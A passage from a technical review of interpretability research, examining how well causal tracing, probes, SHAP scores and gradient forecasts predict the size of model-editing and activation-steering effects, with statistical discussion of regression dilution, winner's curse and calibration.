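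If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.5, its tracing effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922 = 0.54. Researchers repeat the third step for every layer and token position. Restoring a single MLP layer usually recovers little of the probability, so they restore several neighbouring layers together.

Averaged over many facts, the largest MLP effects occur in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this to be where the model recalls the fact, and their editing method, ROME, changes one of these layers. Its default layer for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J is layer 6.

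### Do tracing effects predict edit success?

Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, trying nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = rise in the new answer's probability ÷ largest possible rise

The tracing effect and the rewrite score both normally run from 0 to 1, so they can be compared on a calibration plot. At layer 6 their correlation was −0.13, meaning that facts with larger tracing effects there were slightly harder to change. At most layers it was close to zero. Recalibration can't make such a weak predictor useful, because even the best-fitting line for a correlation of −0.13 would reduce the typical error by less than 1% compared with predicting the average score for every fact.

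ROME's scores left little variation to predict, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, many of which left more room for scores to vary. For each combination, they predicted the rewrite score first from the choice of layer alone, then from the layer and the tracing effect together. The table gives the range across the four editing methods.

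| Goal of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Added by tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 68–95% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 7–75% | 0–1.5 points |
| Make the true answer less likely | 64–93% | 0–0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more likely | 38–91% | 0–1.1 points |
| Give the true answer to the noisy prompt | 35–70% | 0.3–3.2 points |

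The regression gives each layer its own average, so it attributes to the layer anything that average tracing effects could have predicted. This could understate how much tracing effects predict, but even when used alone, they never explained more than 10.4% of the variance.

Tracing was most useful for the last goal, which Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing. It uses the same noisy input and target answer as causal tracing. When they fine-tuned five layers to achieve it, the tracing effect added a statistically significant 3.2 percentage points. But this reduced the typical prediction error by only about 4%, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results. The goal also has little practical use, since few people need a model to answer questions about a scrambled subject.

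The results were no better for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. So the problem isn't just that most facts are spread too widely for one edit to reach.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change can supply the new answer even if the original fact came from other layers. Tracing measures where the model carries a fact, which may not be where a change would take effect.

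A successful edit also provides little evidence that the edited location held the behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that optimal edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model.

### What tracing can still predict

Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token instead of another. The strongest argument for tracing is that it identifies a broad region suitable for editing most facts, even if it can't pick the best layer for each one.

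Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that tracing where information sits predicted editing success well in one model but poorly in another. Both models fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each network and compared average edit success with average tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had declined. A gradient-based method and an ablation method both correlated closely with tracing (0.90 to 0.98 across the two models), so three localisation methods can agree and still be a poor guide to editing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

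*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also offers some evidence in favor of tracing. On Gemma 3, editing the layers that tracing selected worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, though the last three layers are a fairly weak baseline. Three of the gains were under half a percentage point, and the fourth was 4.1 points. On the fifth measure, editing the traced layers scored 2.4 points lower.

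Part of the problem may be that tracing results are unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This is only one example, but if rewording a prompt often moves the result that far, a single trace can't reliably predict how well editing or steering will work.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that later work has confirmed the weak link between tracing and edit success in more models, and it proposes choosing layers with gradients instead of tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, still targets the range of layers with the largest total tracing effect.

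### Predicting a concept without controlling it

In steering, the direction that best predicts whether a concept is present is often not the one that best changes it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call this the "predict/control discrepancy" in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. One cause is that a probe can use any information that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model uses it.

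Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y. Later layers add x to the logit difference between "good" and "bad". They ignore y, which records whether a review contains exclamation marks. Two positive reviews have activations (2, 1) and (0, 1), and two negative reviews have activations (0, −1) and (−2, −1).

A probe that reads y classifies all four reviews correctly, but one that reads x can't separate the two reviews where x is 0. The average logit difference is 2 higher for reviews with y = 1 than for those with y = −1. A researcher might therefore predict that adding (0, 2) will raise the logit difference by 2, but the observed effect is zero.

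The difference of means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). It separates the groups less cleanly than y does, because x varies within each group. But adding it raises the logit difference by 2, because it has an x component.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions given by

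direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives more weight to directions with little variation within groups, like y in the example, and a very large λ gives Δμ. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker steered with each one just hard enough to cause the same side effect on unrelated text.

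For truthfulness, the best probes gave a random true answer a higher score than a random false one 96% to 97% of the time. Used as steering vectors, they shifted the model towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as Δμ in the main experiment. But in all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were.

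### A numerical forecast of steering

Sadeghi and Becker also made one of the few numerical predictions of steering effects. They assumed that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ changes behaviour, which gives

predicted effect, relative to Δμ = relative strength × cosine similarity with Δμ

A direction's relative strength is how hard it can push, compared with Δμ, before it causes the same side effect. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with Δμ and can push 1.3 times as hard, its predicted effect is 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 times that of Δμ. This prediction requires steering on neutral text to find the relative strength, but the target effect has to be measured only for Δμ.

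The table shows each measured effect divided by the predicted one, so 1 means the prediction was exact and 2 means the effect was twice as large as predicted. The unit τ is the average variance within groups. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and measured effects across all 14 directions tested.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
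| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.92 |

For truthfulness in Qwen, the predictions were almost exact at the two larger values of λ, but about a third too high at λ = τ. In Gemma, the measured effects on truthfulness were about twice as large as predicted, despite a correlation of 0.91. Doubling every prediction wouldn't fix this, because the prediction for Δμ is already correct by construction and would become twice as large as it should be.

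Sadeghi and Becker attribute the error to a large component of Gemma's Δμ that has no effect on behaviour. The two-number example shows how this could happen. A push along x has 1.41 times the effect of an equally long push along Δμ, because none of it goes into y, which doesn't affect behaviour. But the cosine similarity between x and Δμ is only 0.71, so at equal strength the formula predicts half the actual effect of pushing along x.

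### Accurate detectors that steer poorly

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several methods for steering four models toward ten simple topics, such as yoga and coffee. They used open-ended prompts and counted how often the topic appeared in the output. Every probe classified its test examples with 100% accuracy, yet probes needed much larger changes to the activations than the best methods did. Because accuracy didn't vary, it couldn't predict which probes would steer better, and a calibration slope can't be fitted.

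The logit lens and the tuned lens, a variant with a learned adjustment, generally did best. To steer with the logit lens, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score of a word such as "yoga" and converted the scores back into an activation. This result fits Billa's argument, described earlier, that steering works when the unembedding step can already decode the concept. The logit lens succeeded around 50% of the time and the tuned lens around 60% while keeping the text about as coherent as usual. Asking the model to discuss the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

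A larger benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. For steering, it used ten instructions per concept, five to choose the coefficient and five to evaluate it. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random example of the concept above a random example without it. A judge scores steering from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
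| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

ReFT-r1, which learns its directions for use in steering, had the lowest detection score of the three methods, but its steering score was more than five times the probe's. The detection scores are almost identical and rank the methods in the wrong order for steering, so rescaling them couldn't produce a useful forecast of steering performance.

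In *AxBench*, selecting sparse autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that these features do steer well if researchers select the right ones. The *AxBench* result suggests that researchers need to select them by something other than detection.

### Strong steering without the expected features

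If a steering vector works by adding a concept, breaking the vector down into features should reveal that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four steering methods at five layers. The expected features appeared among a vector's top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer.

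Vectors trained with gradients had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts, so a forecast based on matching features would have predicted almost no effect for them. Some simpler methods seemed to align with the dictionary's features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. Matches were so rare that they could hardly distinguish strong vectors from weak ones at any scale.

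The dictionary's labels may partly explain Shukla's result. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead, so a vector might contain the right concept under the wrong label. Shukla's result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use those labels to choose a steering vector.

Steering can also change a model's features without changing its behaviour much. In an example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards "service" raised the share of service-related features from 4.41% to 15.91%, but the text stayed similar. The model already mentioned service before steering, so there was less room for a visible effect.

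### SHAP scores and interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP scores, which divide credit for an output among its inputs, predict the effects of changing features in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the model's features, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probes' output. They then steered with 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much each one changed the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

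The rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP scores didn't reliably predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16 that were not statistically significant. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41, but they didn't predict size.

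If the ordinary correlation were also 0.28, the best linear correction would reduce the typical error in predicted size by only about 4%. The reduction may be even smaller, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

One likely reason for the weak results is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed the language model. A probe can rely on features that the model doesn't use, like y in the earlier example. SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, but they were all explaining the same probe. As with causal tracing, agreement between methods didn't mean they could predict an intervention's effect.

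Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features that changed, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word instead, it scored only 0.52, even though the logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

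## Why do predicted and observed effects differ in size?

Some forecasts fail because they rely on something that has little bearing on the intervention's effect, such as a causal tracing result. Others rank effects roughly correctly but get their sizes wrong. Some of these size errors are statistical and come from estimating effects on limited data and then picking the best ones. Others are mechanical and come from how the model responds to a change. Measurement errors arise when the forecast and the test use different questions, answer formats or models.

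| Cause | Type | Usual error in the forecast | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the predictions | Statistical | Too spread out, so the slope is below 1 | Repeat the predictions on fresh prompts |
| Choosing the best result | Statistical | Too high for the winner | Rerun the winner on unused prompts |
| Curved response | Mechanical | Too high or too low | Vary the coefficient, including small values |
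| Self-repair | Mechanical | Usually too high | Hold later components at their original outputs |
| Errors that grow over layers | Mechanical | Too high or too low | Compare predicted and observed changes layer by layer |
| Assuming that a natural-sized push is enough | Mechanical | Far too high | Rescale the vector to the natural change |
| New measure or answer format | Measurement | Too high or too low | Change only the format |
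| New model | Measurement | Often too high | Repeat the coefficient sweep on the new model |

Several of these causes can act at once. A researcher who changes the prompts, the format and the model together can't tell which change altered the effect.

### Noisy predictions flatten the slope

Suppose a researcher measures each vector's effect on 20 prompts and uses the result to predict its effect on new ones. The prediction p is the true effect x plus some noise e, because 20 prompts are only a sample. The observed effect y is x plus separate noise of its own. The calibration slope is then

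slope = covariance of y and p ÷ var(p) = var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(e))

Only x appears in both y and p, so only x contributes to the covariance, but the noise still adds to the variance of p. The fraction on the right is the reliability ratio. It can't exceed 1, so this kind of noise can only lower the slope.

Noise in the predictions doesn't make them too high on average. Suppose the true effects average 2 points with a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. The ratio of true variance to total variance is then 0.5, so a vector predicted to add 4 points should add 3, while one predicted to add 1 should add 1.5. Both effects are closer to the average than predicted, which makes the second larger than its prediction.

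Epidemiologists call this regression dilution bias. *Reflection on modern methods* (Morgan, Cook and colleagues, 2019) estimated its size in UK Biobank measurements taken twice, about four years apart, on roughly 20,000 people. The reliability ratio was about 0.93 for body mass index but 0.65 for a single reading of systolic blood pressure. Some of the difference between visits was probably real change, which would make these ratios too low.

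The same approach works for steering. If a researcher makes two independent sets of predictions for the same vectors, using different prompts, the correlation between the sets estimates the reliability ratio. A slope of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.5 means that noise could explain the whole shortfall. A slope of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.9 means that something else is wrong. Morgan and colleagues' formula gives the number of repeats needed:

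n = (1.96 × (λ² − 1) ÷ (δ × λ))²

Here λ is 1 divided by the reliability ratio, and δ is the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of λ. If λ is 1.5 and δ is 20%, the answer is 67, which in steering would mean repeating the predictions for 67 vectors.

Dividing the slope by the reliability ratio estimates the slope that exact predictions would have given. This helps diagnose why predicted and observed effects differ in size, but the predictions are still noisy and need shrinking before anyone relies on them.

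*Regression dilution bias* notes that the derivation also assumes errors in the predictor are unrelated to errors in the outcome. Using the same prompts to measure both breaks this assumption. If those prompts happen to be easy to steer, the predicted and observed effects rise together and the slope moves back towards 1. In the extreme case, the two measurements are identical and the slope is exactly 1, even if the predictions would be inaccurate on new prompts.

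The steering vector is also an estimate. Braun compared vectors built from small samples with vectors built from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. At 0.9, about a fifth of the vector's squared length lies outside the reference direction. There is no particular reason to expect that random part to change the behaviour, but it makes the vector longer, so it adds noise to any forecast that uses the vector's length, such as Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio.

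### Picking the best of 100 vectors

The same noise causes a bigger problem when a researcher tests many vectors and reports the winner. Take 100 vectors whose true effects average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and add noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

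expected estimate for the winner = 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

expected true effect of the winner = 0.5 × 3.5 ≈ 1.8

The winner should deliver only half of its measured effect on new prompts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general version:

expected overstatement = (1 − reliability ratio) × standard deviation of estimates × m

The factor m is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 candidate vectors and 1.77 for 16. With only four vectors in the example above, the winning vector has an expected estimate of about 1.5 and an expected true effect of 0.7.

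Choosing the vector with the highest score is still worthwhile. A vector picked at random would have an expected effect of 0, and even someone who knew all the true effects could get only 2.5 on average. But using the winning score as the forecast is a mistake. Shrinking every estimate towards the average by the reliability ratio keeps the vectors in the same order and makes the winner's forecast right on average, provided the effects and noise are roughly normal.

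The worst case is when the candidates don't differ at all. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that even if several prompts are equally good, one will score highest on any finite dataset by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments in general, finds that the bias is largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and near-ties. It also finds that aggressive corrections can make the estimate too low.

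Choosing a layer or coefficient carries the same risk. Trying 20 layers with 5 coefficients each gives 100 candidates, and if the researcher scores them all on the evaluation prompts, the best score is biased upwards. The bias will normally be smaller than in the example, because every candidate is scored on the same prompts and neighbouring settings have similar effects, so some of the luck is shared and doesn't affect which candidate scores best.

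*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) used a validation set to choose the coefficient for steering a model away from social bias. The best coefficient, 1.6, raised validation accuracy by 13.6%. Because 1.6 was chosen for performing best on those questions, we should expect a somewhat smaller gain on new ones. The drop might be small, but we can't tell from the validation result alone.

Hu and Tang measured how much selecting on a fixed set of questions can inflate a score, though for prompts rather than steering vectors. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored higher on the set. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

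The formula predicted the average overstatement well, but not the overstatement in individual settings. For the first rewrites accepted with 16 questions, the predicted average was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. In one setting, the formula predicted 5.9 points against an observed 1.9, and in another, 7.0 against 12.9. Each of those settings had only four to six accepted rewrites, so large misses aren't surprising.

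Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias caused by selection, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points because of noise. Only more questions would reduce that noise.

### Vectors far larger than natural changes

Besides curvature, self-repair and errors that grow over layers, the mechanical causes include a mistaken assumption about how large the steering vector should be. A researcher might expect to produce a behaviour with a vector as large as the difference between the model's activations on prompts where it performs the task and prompts where it doesn't.

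In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this expectation on two tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a question. In a second version, Shih and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples so that the pairs no longer demonstrated the task.

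They steered with function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that help a model perform a task. They added the vector once, at the last token of a shuffled prompt, and measured the increase in the margin between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation after every remaining layer with its counterpart from the correct prompt. This raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 82 and 14. The table gives each intervention's average effect over 64 prompts per model, as a share of that reference increase.

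| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Straight-line forecast for natural size | 0.7% | 3.2% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural size, they had almost no effect. A prediction that natural-sized vectors would reproduce the reference effect would have been too high by a factor of about 137 in Qwen and 60 in Llama.

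The last row shows that a proportional response would produce that failure, so the failure isn't evidence of a threshold below which steering doesn't work. A straight line through zero and the full-strength result gives 54 ÷ 77 = 0.7% for Qwen, which matches the observed effect, and 82 ÷ 26 = 3.2% for Llama. The Llama figure is about twice the observed 1.7%, but it falls within the 95% interval of −0.2% to 3.5%.

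These data are too imprecise to forecast the effects of larger interventions from those of natural-sized ones. Multiplying the natural-sized effects by 77 for Qwen and 26 for Llama gives forecasts of 56% and 43%, and the Qwen forecast is very close to the observed effect. But the intervals grow by the same factors, to about −2% to 119% for Qwen and −5% to 91% for Llama. Extrapolating from such small interventions requires a great many prompts.

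The model's own activation may have had so little effect when transplanted at one layer partly because that layer was too early. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8 but built them from attention heads in later layers, so the activation at blocks 7 and 8 may not yet have contained much about the task. The earlier tokens also still carried the shuffled examples, and later layers could attend to them again. Shih and colleagues say they did not rule out other positions, later layers or distributed representations.

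A natural-sized edit can work if it changes something the model later uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state across a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state, using the average difference between activations for two values of one hidden part of the state, without changing the visible text. The model's next state followed the edited value in 80% of tests on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for comparable random edits.

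The direction of the large vectors mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the vector built for the task had an effect of 82%, while four other vectors of equal length had effects between −32% and 8.5%. In Qwen, the vector built for the task had an effect of 54%, less than the 66.5% effect of a vector for a different task, and a random direction had an effect of 17.5%. Much of the effect in Qwen therefore didn't depend on the vector matching the task, so a forecast based on how well it matched would not have accounted for this.

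Shih and colleagues used one task and one layer per model in both experiments with function vectors, and chose them because steering worked well there. The experiments therefore show that a successful vector can be far larger than a natural change, but not whether most successful vectors are.

### When the response isn't a straight line

Other work suggests that small changes to activations can have a less than proportional effect on the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations gradually from one prompt's values to another's. The output barely changed for much of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary. These boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls the stretches where the output barely changes activation plateaus, and notes that models are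 more robust to changes in some directions than in others.

A gradient measured on a plateau underestimates the effect of steering that is strong enough to cross the boundary. Scaling down linearly from the effect of strong steering overestimates the effect of weak steering. Llama's observed effect of 1.7%, compared with a predicted 3.2%, would fit this pattern, but the interval is too wide to tell. Settling the question would require testing several small coefficients on many more prompts.

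Some responses don't resemble a line at all. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent towards five traits and found three patterns:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the coefficient and then collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, medium coefficients made performance worse, while high ones produced a new and stable kind of behaviour.
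- For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the agent's usual habit of asking the user and put nothing in its place.

Neither the vector's length nor the fit of its probe predicted which pattern would appear. The vector for risk calibration failed even though its probe fit better (R² = 0.795) than the probe for deference (R² = 0.737), whose vector worked.

The same coefficient can also change activations by different amounts at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the size of each change was proportional to the typical length of an activation, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a small model to 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore produced changes about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. A prediction based on layer 22 would have failed at layer 24, even if both layers responded the same way to a change of a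 given size.

### Shrinkage isn't universal

Errors in size don't always mean that effects are smaller than predicted. Sadeghi and Becker's forecasts for Gemma, for example, were too small, and in some experiments the predicted sizes are simply right. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used gradients to predict how steering would change the difference between the logits of two answer letters. They give the slope of observed on predicted effects, for lines that pass through zero:

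| Coefficient | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

At the largest coefficient, predictions became less accurate for individual prompts but remained almost the right size overall. These results are averages over four models and three pairs of labels, so high slopes in some cases could have offset low ones in others.

The test was also fairly easy. Gao and colleagues steered about three quarters of the way through each model, at the last token before the answer, so the effect had few layers to pass through. They also measured a logit difference instead of a probability, which avoids one source of curvature. Zhang and Wang's median error of over 40% for patches to the residual stream suggests that slopes won't be 1 everywhere. But Gao and colleagues' result shows that steering effects need not be smaller than a gradient predicts.

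### The same method on another model

An effect measured in one model often serves as an informal forecast for others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how well such forecasts hold across 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function vectors and a related method, task vectors, which replace an activation instead of adding to it. With either method, a model given no examples of a task should perform it about as well as it does with five examples.

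The table gives the share of combinations of model and task that reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

With default settings, a forecast of nearly full performance would have been wrong four times out of five. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in features of the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or attention heads, but found no clear pattern.

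Part of the problem was that the default steering coefficient was 1, and many models needed a larger one. By comparison, Shih and colleagues used 15 and 10. Searching over coefficients, layers and numbers of attention heads raised the success rate from 20% to 52%, so a failure at one setting doesn't show that a method can't work on a model.

But the selection effect may also have inflated that improvement. For a model with 32 layers, da Silva and colleagues searched 2,048 settings and took the best score on just 50 word pairs. If the true accuracy is 50%, a score from 50 pairs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. They describe their figures as optimistic, and the true rate with well-chosen settings is probably between 20% and 52%.

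Scoring rules can also change an effect size. Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of early and late layers. Under the original scoring rule, DoLa raised Llama 7B's score on a truthfulness test by 0.23, from 0.41 to 0.64. That rule could favour or penalise answers for their length, and after they corrected it, the gain was 0.11.

### From multiple choice to open answers

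Many steering results come from multiple-choice questions, because they are easy to score, but these results can carry over poorly to open-ended answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when the question listed two options, but without the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

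One exchange is weak evidence, so Pres and colleagues also took 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour and measured how likely the model was to give answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. They focused on the quarter of answers where the unsteered model most needed to change. On their normalised scale, steering towards corrigibility lowered the log-likelihood of corrigible answers by 0.01 and of the opposite answers by 0.04. Steering towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, lowered the corresponding figures by 0.02 and 0.05 respectively.

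In both cases, the logit difference between the answers moved in the intended direction, but the intended answers became slightly less likely. Steering would count as a success by logit difference, even though the model might be no more likely to show the behaviour in open-ended text.

Open-ended text can also hide an effect. In another example, the model steered towards myopia said it would wait a year for a better car. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have led the model to choose the car available immediately.

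Gao and colleagues compared steering effects on multiple-choice and open answers more directly, using published vectors for three behaviours. Three language models graded the open answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human raters' scores on a sample of 180. The multiple-choice effects are changes in log-likelihood, so the two columns have different units.

| Behaviour and model | Multiple choice | Open answers |
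|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 2 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 (n.s.) |
| Refusal, Llama 2 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 (n.s.) |
| Sycophancy, Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 (n.s.) |
| Sycophancy, Llama 2 7B | −0.29 (n.s.) | 1.74 |

Across the six rows, the correlation between the columns is about −0.04. Six points can't establish much, but they don't support converting one measure into the other with a fixed factor. The effects also don't consistently shrink from multiple-choice questions to open answers. The refusal vectors worked only on multiple-choice questions, while the 7B model's sycophancy vector worked only in open answers.

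### Does steering follow the meaning or the letter?

One reason for such mismatches is that a vector can push the model towards an answer's letter rather than its meaning, as Tan and colleagues' results suggested. Gao and colleagues tested for this by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stood for.

The vectors came from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. A vector that steers from taboo towards expected should therefore favour C. If the options are relabelled so that A means expected, a vector that works through meaning should favour A, while one that works through the letter should still favour C. The table gives average effects over four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length.

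| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

When the questions were relabelled, the average effect on the intended meanings was only 0.29, about 6% of the 4.63 predicted from the original questions. The effect on the original letters fell much less, to an average of 3.39. The vector, coefficient and social situations were unchanged.

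The push towards a label also weakened when the labels changed. On questions where the models understood all the labelling schemes, the average effect on the corresponding label was 2.94 with A, B and C, 1.45 with X, Y and Z, and 0.39 with 1, 2 and 3. A forecast based on the A, B and C result would have been much too high for the other labels, even if it correctly assumed that the vector worked through labels.

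Gao and colleagues used gradients to find the directions that most affect the choice between answer letters. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15% of its squared length but kept 96% of its effect on that choice. They had recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had read the options. When they recorded them before the options appeared, the effect almost vanished.

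The pattern varied by model and task, so a researcher has to run the test for each. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the effect followed the letters in three of the four models but followed the meaning in Qwen. On a set of questions about whether actions are good or bad, the average effect followed the meaning under every relabelling.

Shih and colleagues found a related problem when they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The effect of steering did not switch labels when the assignment did.

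Gao and colleagues averaged vectors from all six ways of assigning letters to the answers, which largely cancels any preference for one letter. This cut the effect on the original multiple-choice questions from 4.62 to 1.26. But when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91, so the averaged vector was better at changing the judgement itself.

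## Should papers report calibration routinely?

A paper that forecasts effect sizes should report how well its forecasts matched the observed effects, including the calibration slope, because forecasts can be too high or too low. This should not be required of every steering paper, since most predict only the direction of an effect.

### Decisions that depend on size

Suppose a company will use a steering vector only if it lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by at most 2 percentage points. A forecasting method predicts falls of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 point for five vectors, so all five look acceptable. The observed falls are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, so only the first vector meets the limit. The correlation between predicted and observed effects is 1, but the calibration slope is 10.

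*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of this problem. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors choose the type of surgery. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the standard measure of ranking unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

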